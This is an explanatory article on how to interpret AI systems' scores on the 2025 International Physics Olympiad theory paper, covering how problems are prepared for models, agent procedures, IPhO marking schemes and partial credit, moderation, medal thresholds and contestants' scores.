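# What a perfect AI score on physics olympiad problems means, judged by olympiad marking schemes and contestants' scores

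## What does an AI system do when it takes the IPhO theory paper?

The International Physics Olympiad (IPhO) is an annual physics competition for secondary-school students. Poland hosted the first one in 1967, with teams from five countries. France hosted 407 contestants from 87 countries in 2025, according to *L'édition 2025 des Olympiades Internationales de Physique en France* (2026) by Obert and Chavel, the two chairs of the organising committee. Under the *Statutes of the International Physics Olympiads*, a country normally sends a team of five students, who compete individually. None of them may have begun university or be older than twenty.

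Contestants sit two five-hour examinations on separate days. The experimental examination is worth 20 points. In 2025, contestants built balances to measure the Earth's magnetic field and dropped steel balls into sand to find how crater size depends on the ball's energy, as Chandler (2025) describes in *France hosts 55th International Physics Olympiad*. The theory examination is worth 30 points, ten for each of three problems. Researchers give AI systems the theory examination because a program that produces text cannot carry out the experiments.

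The 2025 instruction sheet, available in Hungarian as the IPhO's *Általános tudnivalók* (2025), lists a pen, a pencil, an eraser, a ruler, a protractor and a calculator as the contestant's equipment for the theory paper. The host country writes the problems, and the leaders of the national delegations can change or reject them. The problems have to cover at least four areas of school physics and should need only standard high-school mathematics. Under the IPhO regulations, about half the students should get more than half the marks, so problem-setters fit the paper's difficulty to the students who will take it rather than to a fixed level of mastery in physics.

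### The structure of a theory problem

The three IPhO 2025 theory problems average about five pages and five figures each, according to Huang (2026), *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent*. Each problem has three or four parts, labelled A to D, and each part contains three to six sub-problems, the smallest separately numbered questions. There are 40 sub-problems in all, worth 0.2 to 2 points each.

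*Hydrogen and galaxies*, the first of the three problems in the 2025 IPhO theory paper, starts with the speed of an electron in a hydrogen atom and ends with an alternative to Newton's second law that some astronomers use to explain how galaxies rotate. The second problem is about a clock powered by changes in atmospheric pressure, which the British clockmaker James Cox invented in 1765. The third is about how champagne bubbles grow, why they make a sound when they burst, and how high the cork flies.

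Within a part, the sub-problems build on one another. Part C of the clock problem is a good example. A cistern of mercury and an airless tube dipping into it hang from cables on either side of a block, and the block can slide a short way along a table between two stops. When atmospheric pressure rises, mercury moves up into the tube, the tube becomes heavier, and the cables pull the block to one side. In C.1 contestants find how much friction would hold the block still for ever. In C.2 they imagine the block held against a stop, at a distance X from the centre, and work out the net pull of the cables when the pressure is at its average value. The answer is

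T = 4ρgX · BC / (B + C),

where ρ is the density of mercury, g the acceleration due to gravity, and B and C the cross-sections of the tube's upper bulb and of the cistern. The direction matters as much as the size. Whichever vessel has risen loses mercury to the one that has sunk, so the imbalance grows as the block moves, and the pull is outward, towards the stop.

C.3 depends on this. Contestants have to work out when the clock runs by comparing the push available from a swing in pressure with the sum of friction and the outward pull. If the push is larger, the block travels back and forth and the clock gains energy; if it is smaller, the block slides to one stop and stays there. In C.4 they choose the friction and the distance that yield the most energy, and in C.5 they compare that energy with the work done by the atmosphere. A student who gets the direction wrong in C.2 therefore starts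 questions worth another 4.7 points with a wrong understanding of the machine, though markers may still give credit for later steps.

The figures contain information that the text does not repeat. To answer C.4 of the first problem, contestants must read the positions of three peaks off a radio spectrum. In several other sub-problems, contestants answer by shading a region, sketching a curve, or marking a map of the galaxy.

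The paper is also long for the time available. Some delegations in 2025 thought it was too long, and Obert and Chavel record the same complaint from earlier years.

### From printed paper to model and back

A large language model is a program that takes in text, and in many current systems images, and produces text in reply. Someone must first convert the printed paper into text and images, which takes judgement. Huang found that automatic extraction from the PDF files often introduces errors, and so copied the text by hand, cropped the figures, split those with two panels, and placed each figure just before the paragraph that first mentions it. Where a question referred to a table on the separate answer sheet, Huang added the table.

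The figures are cropped because Gemini, the Google model in this experiment, represents every image with a fixed number of tokens, the small units into which a model breaks its input. At Huang's setting, each image got about 2,240 tokens, and wide empty margins would waste some of them. These preparation steps don't change the physics, but Huang did not measure how much each one contributes to the score, and two groups that prepare the same paper differently give their models slightly different exams.

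Some models don't accept images, so researchers give them a written description of each figure instead. *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of models on science olympiads, tested the effect of this substitution on twelve models that do accept images. The test used twelve questions that depend on a figure, four each from physics, chemistry and biology. The models earned an average of 72.75% of the marks with the original images, 71.73% with careful descriptions and 49.85% with neither. On this small set, a good description was nearly as useful as the picture. A description can also leave the model with less work than a contestant has, since whoever writes down where the peaks of a graph lie has already read the graph.

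The researcher must also choose between giving the model a whole problem at once and giving it the sub-problems one at a time. In the second arrangement, the model answers A.1, then receives A.2 with its own answer to A.1 still in the conversation, and so on. Zhao and colleagues tried both with four models on four contests, and every model scored higher on every contest when it received one sub-problem at a time. On the IPhO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 20.80 to 25.63 points out of 30, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 24.19 to 27.30.

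Huang also gave the model the sub-problems one at a time, reasoning that this best mimics how a human contestant works. But a contestant can read ahead, and can go back to C.2 if C.3 gives an absurd result, whereas the model must answer each sub-problem before it receives the next. Its earlier answers, including wrong ones, stay in the conversation, and Huang warns that even a minor early mistake can mislead the model in everything that follows.

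The system answers in text, including equations. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the version Huang used, cannot output a sketch, so Huang instructed it to describe each required drawing in words, precisely enough for a reader to draw it.

### What an agent adds

Many of the published scores come from an agent, which is a language model combined with a procedure and tools, such as a program that calls the model several times and merges the attempts. *Physics Supernova* (Qiu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference its agent made on the 2025 theory paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 21.4 points over five runs by itself and 23.5 inside the agent. The agent alternates between reasoning about what to do next and calling a tool. One tool passes a figure to a model whose only task is to read it, and another looks for errors in a draft answer.

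Some of the extra points came from more accurate readings of the radio spectrum in the first problem. The three peaks lie at 0.03, 0.15 and 0.26 megahertz. Without the tool, the model typically put them at 0.05, 0.16 and 0.28. With it, the readings were usually within 0.01 of the correct values. A contestant who misread the graph in the same way would lose marks even if they understood the physics.

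Huang built a simpler agent around Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. For each sub-problem of the clock problem, the model writes four separate, unrevised solutions. It then looks for errors in two of them together and writes a corrected solution, and does the same with the other two. Finally it merges the two results into one answer, and only that answer goes into the conversation for the next sub-problem. Huang reasons that finding the wrong one of two conflicting solutions is easier than judging a single solution alone. Some of the unrevised solutions to C.2 did have the force pointing inwards, and the merging removed the error every time.

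The other two problems require measurements on figures. For these, the agent lets the model write a short computer program to locate points on the image, takes each measurement three times, and keeps the median. A contestant can measure with a ruler, but no contestant gets to compare several independent attempts at every question before handing in an answer, so the score reflects both the model and the procedure.

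### Two ways to read a score

A score such as 23.5 out of 30 means little without something to compare it with. Specialists in educational testing distinguish two kinds of comparison. The National Academies Press defines a norm-referenced score as one interpreted by comparison with the performance of other people in a specified population. Lumen Learning gives the example of a third-grade pupil who scores at the 90th percentile on an achievement test. The parents learn that the child did better than about nine in ten of the comparison group, but not whether the child can do long division.

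A score is criterion-referenced when we interpret it by what the tasks required, regardless of who else took them. In a driving test, for example, the examiner passes anyone who drives to the required standard, even if every candidate that day does. Ohio University defines the criterion as a domain of performance, which is a demanding condition. The manoeuvres in a driving test represent what drivers do on the road, but it is much less obvious what domain three problems about galaxies, a mercury clock and champagne represent.

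IPhO medals are norm-referenced, since gold goes to roughly the top twelfth of contestants each year, whatever their scores. The points look criterion-referenced, because each corresponds to a definite step in a solution. A result can therefore show that an AI system did better than every student without showing that it did everything the problems required.

Both readings become difficult near the top of the scale. A test is saturated when the systems being compared score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 tests for language models, calls a test saturated if the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that models have reached on it. If only the first condition holds, the study calls this stagnation, because later models' scores may still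 diverge.

Saturation always depends on who takes the test. A sheet of multiplication questions may rank a class of eight-year-olds well but be useless for ranking accountants, who will all get everything right. The accountants' full marks still show that they can multiply. Similarly, Akhtar and colleagues say that if a test was a valid measure of a task to begin with, saturation can mean that AI models have solved the task. They also distinguish saturation from reaching the human level, since models may pass the best human score and still differ measurably from one another.

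In March 2026 Huang reported that the Gemini agent had scored 30 out of 30 on the 2025 theory paper in each of five runs. Huang acknowledges that the problems may have been in the model's training data, because the model came out after the examination. Even if they were not, the result could show how able the system is at physics, or only that a paper written to distinguish between secondary-school students can no longer measure that ability. As with the accountants, both may be partly true. How far each is true depends on what a marker has to find in a solution before awarding full marks.

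## How does a marking scheme turn a solution into points?

A marking scheme is the official list of steps in each sub-problem, with the points that a marker gives for each step. The steps are small at the IPhO. The first sub-problem of *Hydrogen and galaxies* asks for the speed of an electron and is worth 0.2 points, with 0.1 for using Newton's second law and 0.1 for the resulting formula. A contestant who gets stuck or ends with a wrong answer keeps the points for the steps that were right, which is called partial credit.

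### From draft to final mark

The people who write the problems usually write the marking scheme too. In 2016 the hosts, Switzerland and Liechtenstein, gave both jobs to one team of about seventeen people, according to their final report, IPhO's *47th International Physics Olympiad* (2016). The team developed four theory problems, testers tried them in two rounds, and the hosts selected three. In France in 2025, a scientific committee of 25 researchers and teachers worked in secret on both the problems and the marking, Reflets de la Physique reports.

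Before each examination, the host presents the problems, the solutions and a proposed marking scheme to the International Board, which consists of the delegation leaders. Under the IPhO statutes, the Board makes the final decision on the wording of the problems and on the marking guidelines. If two thirds of its members reject a theory problem, the host must replace it with a spare. Leaders can also vote that the paper is too long, but then the host chooses what to cut. A leader may propose a particular cut only where the physics is wrong or poor, because leaders could otherwise try to remove whatever their own students would find hard.

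The markers also hold their own meeting to settle the final and most detailed version of the scheme. Three Board members attend and may advise them, to keep the scheme within the traditions of the competition.

The host's markers then grade the scripts. In 2025, France had 82 of them. The host also gives leaders copies of their own students' scripts and at least twelve hours to mark them. Each script can therefore have two sets of marks, one from markers who have applied the same scheme to many solutions and one from a leader who knows the student and wants them to do well. Leaders and examiners discuss the differences at moderation. A leader may be able to explain a sentence written in a language the marker can't read, and the 2016 papers existed in 51 languages. If they still disagree about a mark, the Board decides.

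Moderation corrects mistakes, but it also gives leaders a chance to bargain. The host calculates the medal thresholds, the lowest totals that earn each medal, from the marks before moderation, so an extra point for one student can't deprive another of a medal. The points most worth arguing for are those that lift a student over a threshold. According to the Board's minutes from the 2019 IPhO, moderation raised gold medals from 29 to 34, silvers from 62 to 66 and bronzes from 92 to 101.

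Leaders had argued about this openly two years earlier, according to the minutes of the 2017 IPhO. Canada's representative said that people often ask for points because a student needs them to reach a threshold, not because it is fair. Israel's representative said that markers held points back to keep the number of medals down. They would agree completely that a student deserved 2 more points and then offer 0.3. Israel proposed setting the thresholds after moderation. Denmark objected that leaders would then fight for every 0.005 of a point. The vote was 89 to 54 in favour, but the proposal failed because it needed two thirds.

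In the same year, the organisers' marking was so inconsistent that ordinary moderation could not fix it. The Board instead let leaders request a different class of medal, with reasons, and it named no overall winner. Moderation works when the two sides disagree about a few steps in a script, so it depends on the first marking being roughly right.

### The mass of a galaxy's bulge, line by line

Sub-problem B.2 of *Hydrogen and galaxies* is short enough to follow from beginning to end. Contestants get a rotation curve for the spiral galaxy NGC 6946. This graph plots the speed of an object in a circular orbit against its distance from the galaxy's centre. A red curve on the graph shows what the speeds would be if all of the galaxy's mass were in the bulge, the region within one kiloparsec (about 3,300 light years) of the centre. Contestants have to deduce the mass of the bulge from the red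 curve.

Outside the bulge, the acceleration due to gravity at a distance r from the centre is GM/r², where M is the mass of the bulge and G is the gravitational constant. An object that moves in a circle at speed v accelerates towards the centre at v²/r. Setting the two equal gives

M = v²r/G.

The contestant now needs one point on the red curve, beyond its peak. In the official solution, the speed is 20 kilometres per second at a distance of 10 kiloparsecs, or 3.09 × 10²⁰ metres. That gives

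M = (2 × 10⁴)² × (3.09 × 10²⁰) / (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹) ≈ 1.9 × 10³⁹ kg,

which is about 9 × 10⁸ times the mass of the Sun. The IPhO marking scheme divides the 0.5 points for this calculation equally among five lines:

| Line | What the marker looks for | Points |
|---|---|---|
| B.2.1 | The field at distance r depends on the mass inside r: g = GM(r)/r² | 0.1 |
| B.2.2 | The field outside the bulge, where M(r) is simply the mass of the bulge | 0.1 |
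| B.2.3 | The formula for the mass, M = v²r/G | 0.1 |
| B.2.4 | The right speed, read from the graph | 0.1 |
| B.2.5 | The mass as a number, within 25% of the official value | 0.1 |

A contestant can earn the first 0.3 points without reading any values off the graph, but the last 0.2 depend on the reading and the arithmetic.

The tolerance of 25% allows any mass between about 6.8 × 10⁸ and 11.3 × 10⁸ solar masses. The formula squares the speed, so the tolerance on the speed is tighter. A contestant who reads the curve at 10 kiloparsecs has to get a speed between about 17 and 22 kilometres per second. The choice of point also matters. Huang found that the printed curve falls more steeply than the formula allows, so points nearer the peak give larger masses.

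Tolerances elsewhere in the problem depend on how precisely a contestant could be expected to work. In B.3, contestants estimate the mass of the whole visible galaxy, and the nearest power of ten is good enough. In C.4, they calculate the speeds of three sources from peaks that lie exactly on the grid lines of a graph. The examiners allowed a tolerance of 0.01 kilometres per second there, only because some contestants would use a rounded value for the speed of light.

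Two physics olympiad gold medallists, both of whom had placed in the world top ten, graded several AI models' solutions to the 2025 exam for Zhao and colleagues. The medallists worked together and agreed on a score for each item. They gave 0.3 of the 0.5 points for B.2 to OpenAI's GPT-5, noting that its theoretical analysis was correct but that it used the wrong point on the correct curve.

The five lines account for this score. GPT-5 earns B.2.1, B.2.2 and B.2.3 for the correct theory. It loses B.2.4 for choosing the wrong point on the graph, and B.2.5 because the mass calculated from that point falls outside the tolerance. One bad choice therefore loses two fifths of the points, even if all the arithmetic after it is correct. If only the final answer counted, GPT-5 would have scored zero.

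The medallists had more room for judgement on C.4, where they gave GPT-5 0.3 points out of 0.6. Its formulas were again strong, but it misread the frequencies of the peaks. The formula line in C.4 is worth only 0.1, and the other lines are for the numerical values of three frequencies, three speeds and three distances. The other 0.2 points must therefore have come from these numerical lines, either because some of the readings were acceptable or because the medallists gave credit for numbers that followed correctly from wrong ones.

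Long answers do not earn partial credit by themselves. In the problem about the mercury clock, GPT-5 wrote detailed, mutually consistent equations for C.1 and C.2, the questions about friction and the pull of the cables. The medallists gave it no points for either, because the model had missed that the total force is conserved, so its equations described a different machine from the one in the problem.

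### The same formula under other schemes

Each host decides how to divide the points, so the same work can earn different amounts in different years. A 2017 problem also asked for the mass of a galaxy from the speed of an orbiting object, and the answer was again v²r/G. IPhO's *Solutions/Marking Scheme T1* for that year lists the balance of forces and the formula as a single entry worth 0.5 points. In 2025, contestants got the same 0.5 points for the theory, the graph reading and the number together. The single entry includes no rule for a student who sets up the balance correctly and then makes a mistake in the algebra, so the markers have to agree on one.

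A 2023 problem about neutron stars is marked differently. Its first question asks which size of atomic nucleus is most tightly bound per particle. IPhO's *Solution / marking scheme* gives all 0.9 points for the correct answer, 50, and 0.8 for an answer that is close but not rounded to a whole number. Contestants who don't get the answer can still earn "partial points" for steps, such as 0.2 for the formula for the binding energy per particle and 0.1 for setting its derivative to zero.

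The difference is largest for a contestant who writes down the right number with little or no working. In 2023 that number earned full marks. On B.2 in 2025, the same contestant would get 0.1 for the value of the mass and perhaps 0.1 for the reading, but the three theory lines require formulas. *Marking*, an undated set of general rules for IPhO markers, gives no points for a correct result on the answer sheet if the working behind it is completely wrong.

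### Other methods and earlier mistakes

Contestants don't have to use the official method to earn points. The 2025 scheme gives the point for B.2.1 to anyone who reaches the formula through Gauss's theorem, a general law relating a gravitational field to the mass that produces it, "or another method resulting in an equivalent result". The official solution also allows contestants to use the law for a single mass and intuit that only the mass inside the orbit counts. Under the mark scheme for the British school contest *Physics Challenge 2016* (2016), "equivalent valid reasoning should gain equal credit".

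This rule is easy to apply when the other method passes through the same intermediate results. It is harder to apply when the contestant's method does not produce some of the listed results. Under the rules in *Marking*, a marker who finds a correct answer with working that is not in the official solution must discuss it with the problem's author or the other markers. This is partly to ensure that contestants who find the same unexpected shortcut get the same points.

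An elegant shortcut earns no more points than the standard solution. The 2019 IPhO had a separate prize for the most creative solution.

Wrong answers cause a different difficulty, because sub-problems build on one another. Suppose that in A.1, contestants must find the average speed of a cyclist who covers 600 metres in 120 seconds. In A.2, they must find how long the cyclist needs to cover 1,500 metres at the same speed. Each question is worth one point, and the correct answers are 5 metres per second and 300 seconds.

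A student makes a division mistake in A.1 and gets 6 metres per second, then uses the right method in A.2, dividing 1,500 by 6 to get 250 seconds. Both answers are wrong, but the student loses only the point for A.1 and scores one out of two. Under a practice called error carried forward, markers give credit for later steps that are right except for the earlier mistake. If they only compared each answer with the official one, the student would score zero.

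*Marking* also sets limits. If a wrong number is ridiculous, the answers calculated from it lose their points too. A student who finds that the cyclist travels at 500 metres per second, faster than sound, should notice the mistake, and earns nothing for then calculating that the rest of the ride takes three seconds. The same rule applies to a formula with the wrong dimensions. A student who divides time by distance to find a speed gets 0.2 seconds per metre, which is not a speed, and earns nothing for anything that follows from that formula. The *Physics Challenge 2016* mark scheme makes a similar exception for "plainly ridiculous" results.

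Some marking schemes include an allowance for earlier errors in a particular line. The International Chemistry Olympiad's *Theory Marking Scheme* (2025) gives full marks for a wrong molecular structure if it is consistent with the contestant's structure for the related compound isocaryophyllene and includes the right amount of added hydrogen. The marker then has to work out what the right answer would have been if the contestant's earlier answer had been correct.

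Giving credit for work that follows from an earlier mistake can be difficult in physics, because some mistakes change the situation that later parts ask about. In the clock problem, a contestant who gets the direction of the pull wrong in C.2 still has a formula with the right dimensions and a sensible size. A marker can still credit a correct comparison of forces in C.3, but it is less clear how to mark conclusions that make sense only if the pull acts in the wrong direction.

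Under the rules in *Marking*, markers also deduct 0.1 points for each numerical answer with the wrong number of significant figures and for each minor mathematical mistake. They give no points for a number with a missing or wrong unit. If a student gives two solutions and doesn't cross out the wrong one, the marker grades the wrong one.

### What partial credit is for

Partial credit lets examiners distinguish between contestants who don't reach the answer. Three contestants might all fail to find the mass in B.2. One derives the formula but misreads the graph, one writes down only the law of gravity, and one writes nothing. Under the five lines, they score 0.3, 0.1 and 0. If only the final answer earned points, all three would get 0.

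The IPhO has many such students by design. The problem-setters aim for about half the students to get more than half the marks, so the other half should score 15 points or fewer on the theory paper. A student near that level has left much of the paper undone, for lack of time or understanding, and their marks depend on how far they got in each of some forty sub-problems. Huang calls the division into small steps "nice to contestants because incremental progress is credited".

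Chen, a mathematics olympiad coach, objects to giving points for small steps. Chen says the usual argument for these points is that they avoid discouraging students who solve few problems. Chen would rather add an easy problem to the paper, because giving a point for a small observation also gives coaches a reason to teach students to collect such points. Physics coaches have the same incentive, since a student can sometimes earn 0.1 points just for writing down Newton's second law in the right place. But a five-hour IPhO paper is used to rank about four hundred contestants, and without points for steps, a large share of them would tie on many questions.

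How well a line in the scheme separates contestants depends on how many of them earn its points. If fifty out of a hundred earn them, the line distinguishes each of those fifty from each of the other fifty, which makes 2,500 pairs. If ninety-five earn them, it distinguishes only 95 × 5 = 475 pairs, the same as if only five did, and if everyone earns them, it distinguishes none. Examiners still need some easy lines to separate the weakest contestants from one another and some hard ones to separate the strongest, but most of the useful lines are those that a middling contestant may or may not get.

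As a result, the scheme distinguishes contestants best in the middle of the scale. Two contestants with 13 and 17 points may differ on dozens of its lines. For example, one may have understood rotation curves and the other got further on the clock problem, while both ran out of time on the champagne problem. A contestant with 29.5 points could have lost the half point by misreading one graph, rounding two answers badly and making a minor algebra slip, or by not understanding B.2 at all. Contestants with 30 points earned every line, so the scheme can't distinguish between them.

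## How are contestants ranked, and what do their scores look like?

The organisers add each contestant's theory and experimental scores and rank everyone by the total out of 50. Medals depend on this ranking. Under the IPhO statutes, 8% of contestants should get gold, 25% gold or silver, 50% a medal, and 67% at least an honourable mention. The organisers convert each percentage to a number of contestants, rounding up, and find the total score that this many contestants reached. The International Board adopts these thresholds if at least half its members vote for them.

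In 2025 there were 406 contestants, and 8% of that is 32.48, which rounds up to 33 golds. By the same arithmetic, 102 students should get gold or silver, 203 a medal and 273 at least an honourable mention. The final counts are usually higher because the organisers set the thresholds before moderation, which then raises some students' scores above them. Qiu and colleagues record that 37 students won gold in 2025. In 2024, 197 students took part, and the rule gave 16 golds, which rose to 18 after moderation, according to the minutes of IPhO (2024). About 9% of contestants won gold in both years.

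### The 2016 proposal to change the rule

The surplus used to be larger. In 2016 the rule gave 32 golds for 398 contestants, but after moderation there were 47, or nearly 12%. At that year's final meeting, Eli Raz of Israel proposed setting the thresholds after moderation and changing the shares to 12% gold, 18% silver, 25% bronze and 17% honourable mentions (minutes, IPhO 2016). He based these shares on the average already being awarded, so the number of medals would have stayed about the same. With the thresholds set later, leaders would not have known how many points a student needed while they were arguing about the student's script.

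Raz's main complaint was that leaders who fight for a student just below a medal threshold neglect others who deserve more points but have no medal within reach. Raz also objected to the effect on the proportions of medals. Under the statutes there should be about two silvers for every gold, but in 2016 there were 74 silvers and 47 golds. Raz thought the proportions awarded should match the statutes for the sake of the competition's reputation.

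Jaan Kalda, who spoke for Saudi Arabia, defended the existing system. Kalda said that nobody remembers the points, only the medal, so leaders are right to spend their limited time where it can change a medal. Arshad Momen of Bangladesh added that countries with few leaders would suffer if every tenth of a point became worth arguing over for every student, since rich countries can bring more people to check the marks.

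Lasse Frant of Finland pointed out that few students end up just short of a threshold, because leaders know the thresholds during moderation and will look very hard for a missing 0.1 points. The final list therefore has few totals just below each threshold, a result of bargaining that has little to do with physics. If the thresholds came after moderation, Frant said, many more students would miss a medal by a tenth of a point.

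The surplus of golds has shrunk, although the statutes still have the old medal shares and the organisers still set the thresholds before moderation. There were nine more golds than the rule gives in 2022, five more in 2023, two more in 2024 and four more in 2025.

### The older rule

The IPhO used to award medals by comparing each contestant's score with the top three scores, rather than to fixed shares of contestants. Real Sociedad Española de Física's *Estatutos de las Olimpiadas de Física* gives an earlier version of the statutes, accepted in Padova in 1999 and amended in Leicester in 2000. Under that version, the average total of the three best contestants counted as 100%. Gold required at least 90% of that average, silver 78%, bronze 65% and an honourable mention 50%, with each threshold rounded down to a whole number of points.

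Suppose the three best contestants score 45, 43 and 41. Their mean is 43, and 90% of that is 38.7, which is rounded down, so gold starts at 38 points. Silver starts at 33 and bronze at 27. The number of golds depends on how many contestants reach 38 points, so there could be five or fifty. If the winner scores 48 instead of 45, the mean rises to 44 and the gold threshold to 39, and a student with 38 points gets silver rather than gold. Under the present rule, the winner's margin doesn't affect anyone else's medal.

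Both rules judge contestants against one another, but the older one compared each contestant with the three best, and the present one compares each with the whole field. The present rule also guarantees medals to half the contestants, however far ahead the top scorers are. Jan Mostowski of Poland recalled in 2016 that many team leaders had wanted more medals because they make it easier to get support at home.

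The older rule applied to the international olympiad itself and was still in the statutes in 2000. It changed sometime between then and 2016, because the 2016 minutes treat 8% gold and 17% silver as the existing rule. The Spanish society's page still wrongly presents the 2000 text as the one in force.

### Thresholds from year to year

The Board's minutes give the thresholds for several recent olympiads, including those of IPhO (2022) and IPhO (2023). The last two rows have no thresholds because none appear in Chandler's report on the 2025 olympiad or in *High schoolers compete in European and International Physics Olympiads* (Simmons, 2026).

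| Year | Contestants | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 398 | 39.8 | 30.7 | 22.7 |
| 2022 | 368 | 23.70 | 16.05 | 11.65 |
| 2023 | 394 | 35.6 | 25.2 | 17.4 |
| 2024 | 197 | 33.92 | 19.35 | 12.49 |
| 2025 | 406 | – | – | – |
| 2026 | nearly 400 | – | – | – |

The gold threshold in 2025 was at most 39.4 points in total. Qiu and colleagues found that the lowest theory score among the gold medallists was 19.4, and the experiments could add at most 20 points.

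A total of 30 points would have earned gold in 2022, silver in 2023 or 2024, and bronze in 2016, partly because some papers are harder than others. If every contestant lost five points to one badly designed question, all the thresholds would fall by five and the same students would get the same medals. The 2022 and 2023 contests were similar in size, with students from 75 and 82 countries, yet the gold threshold rose by almost 12 points. Students did not get that much better at physics in a year, so most of the difference must come from the examinations and how the hosts marked them.

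The Board voted in April to cancel the 2022 olympiad planned for Belarus, and Switzerland ran a remote competition in July instead. The thresholds are for total scores, so they don't show whether the low marks came from the theory paper or the experiments.

The bronze threshold is also a rough guide to how the average contestant did, because the organisers set it close to the median of the preliminary marks. If the papers were as hard as the regulations intend, it would be near 25 out of 50. In 2016 it was 22.7, and the final marks were roughly symmetric about 25. Marks since then have been well below that target. The median contestant scored about 17 points in 2023 and fewer than 12 in 2022.

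This evidence is useful because IPhO keeps the lowest results private. Only Board members and others admitted to Board meetings may know the marks of students who receive just a certificate of participation. A public ranking therefore leaves out roughly the bottom third of contestants, so an average calculated from it would be too high.

The thresholds also depend on who competes. In a field of 400, for example, 32 students get gold. If the weakest 200 stay at home, there are only 16 golds, so the gold threshold rises and the students in places 17 to 32 drop to silver with the same scores. But if the absent 200 include 20 of the best 32, the 16 golds go to the remaining 12 and to four students who would otherwise have had silver, and the threshold falls.

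When Iran hosted the International Physics Olympiad in 2024, the United States and several European teams went to the European Physics Olympiad instead because their governments advised against travel to Iran. The field was half the size of the year before. The gold threshold fell by less than 2 points from 2023, while silver fell by almost 6 and bronze by almost 5, so the gap between gold and silver grew from 10.4 points to 14.6. This may be because the very best students still came but fewer of those just behind them did. However, the paper also changed, and one with a few very hard questions and many of medium difficulty could have a similar effect, so the thresholds alone aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

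The absence of even one strong team affects who wins gold. All five American students won gold in 2025. Without them there would have been 401 contestants, and 8% of 401 still rounds up to 33, so about five golds would have gone to lower-ranked students. The American team stayed away again in 2026 because of a warning about travel to Colombia.

### The scores of 2025

Chandler reports that Hyeokjoon Lee of South Korea won in 2025 with 43.2 points out of 50. Tong Pengyu of China came second and had the best theory score, 29.2 out of 30. That figure appears in *HiPhO* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025), which compares language models with contestants at physics olympiads. Zhao and colleagues take the same figure from the official ranking.

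Tong came within 0.8 points of a perfect theory score but had a total of at most 43.2, so Tong scored at most 14 of the 20 points in the experimental examination. Lee's theory score was at most 29.2, so Lee must have scored at least 14 in the experiments. Ionut-Gabriel Stan of Romania, who had the best experimental mark, was eighth overall.

The best theory score in 2024 was 29.4, according to Yu and colleagues. So no student got full marks in theory in either year, though the top scorer came very close both times.

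Most gold medallists were much further from full marks. Qiu and colleagues found that the medallists' median theory score in 2025 was 22.8, so half of them lost more than 7 points on the three problems. Scores were also more spread out towards the top. Qiu and colleagues placed two AI results in the human ranking by theory score. A score of 23.5 ranked 14th and a score of 21.4 ranked 30th, so about 16 students scored within the 2.1 points between them. The 13 students above 23.5 were spread over almost 6 points. One extra point would have moved a contestant with 22 past about eight others, but would probably have moved a contestant with 27 past only two or three.

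The three problems contributed very unequally to this spread. To be in the top tenth on *Hydrogen and galaxies*, a contestant needed about 9.0 points out of 10. On the champagne problem it took 8.0, and on the clock problem only 5.0. (The sum of these marks, 22, is higher than the theory score a student needed to be in the top tenth overall, because the students who did best on one problem were often not the same as those who did best on another. The 37th-best theory score was 20.8.)

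About forty contestants scored 9 points or more on the galaxy problem. At most one point separated them, so the problem did little to rank the strongest students. On the clock problem, about nine in ten contestants got no more than half the marks, so the upper half of the scale separated only the top tenth. Tong lost only 0.8 points on the whole paper and so must have scored at least 9.2 out of 10 on this problem. Part C of the problem, with the sliding block and its outward pull, is worth 6.7 points, and Qiu and colleagues rate it as highly novel for a physics olympiad and heavy on calculation.

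The best students can therefore score close to full marks on one problem in a paper and well below full marks on another. A theory score of 23 might consist of 9, 6 and 8 on the three problems, which is typical of a strong contestant, or 6, 9 and 8, which would be remarkable. Both contestants would receive the same medal if their experimental marks were equal.

Contestants' scores can also include marks for answers they never wrote. Brian Zhang of the American team noticed an error in the first question of the theory examination and did not answer it. The organisers gave Zhang full credit for the question, which seems fair because Zhang had understood it better than the people who set it.

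Medals in 2025 were based on the total score, as always, so there is no official gold threshold for theory alone. Researchers who want one for comparison with AI systems have constructed their own in different ways.

### Faulty kits in 2026

The 2026 olympiad took place in Bucaramanga, Colombia. The theory problems covered hydrostatics, solar cookers and paramagnetic materials, and the experimental problem covered gas laws and vapour pressure. According to Simmons, some students could not finish the experimental work because their kits were faulty, and the Board revised the scoring system to accommodate them.

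Simmons does not describe the revision, which could have been done in at least two ways. Suppose a broken part stops a student from attempting questions worth 5 of the 20 points, and the student gets 12 of the remaining 15. The examiners could scale this up to 16 out of 20, assuming the student would have done equally well on the questions they missed. They could also drop the affected questions for everybody, and then students with working kits would lose any points they had earned on them. The two methods can rank the same students differently. Neither would change anybody's theory score, but each could change who gets gold, and therefore the range of theory scores among the gold medallists.

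Much less is public about the 2026 results than about the 2025 results, and even the number of contestants is uncertain. The Pioneer's *India tops International Physics Olympiad 2026 with 5 gold medals* (2026) reports 381 students from 87 countries, Simmons reports nearly 400 from 84, and Singapore's Ministry of Education (2026) reports over 400 from more than 90.

National reports imply that at least 33 of the 381 contestants, or 8.7%, won gold. The rule gives 31 for a field of that size. India's five students all won gold, and the country shared first place with China, Kazakhstan, Russia, South Korea and Taiwan, which implies 30 golds among the six teams. Singapore won one more, as did Lithuania (Lithuania's Ministry of Education, Science and Sport, *Lithuanian students won a gold medal at the International Physics Olympiad*, 2026) and Israel (Ghermezian, *Israeli Team Wins 5 Medals, Including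 Gold, at International Physics Olympiad*, 2026).

None of these reports includes a winning total, a best theory score or the marks on individual problems. Zhao and colleagues tested AI models on the 2025 and 2026 theory papers, but they give human reference scores only for 2025. So a model's 28 points on the 2026 paper can't yet be placed among the contestants' scores, as 23.5 points on the 2025 paper can.

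## Which AI systems have scored full or nearly full marks, and under what conditions?

The first AI systems tested on the 2025 theory paper scored in the low twenties. In September 2025, Qiu and colleagues reported an average of 23.5 points for their agent, Physics Supernova, which runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human experts, some of them former olympiad medallists, graded every solution against the official marking scheme. The agent lost 6.5 points on average, 3.9 of them on the clock problem. It earned 3.6 of the 6.7 points in the part about the sliding block.

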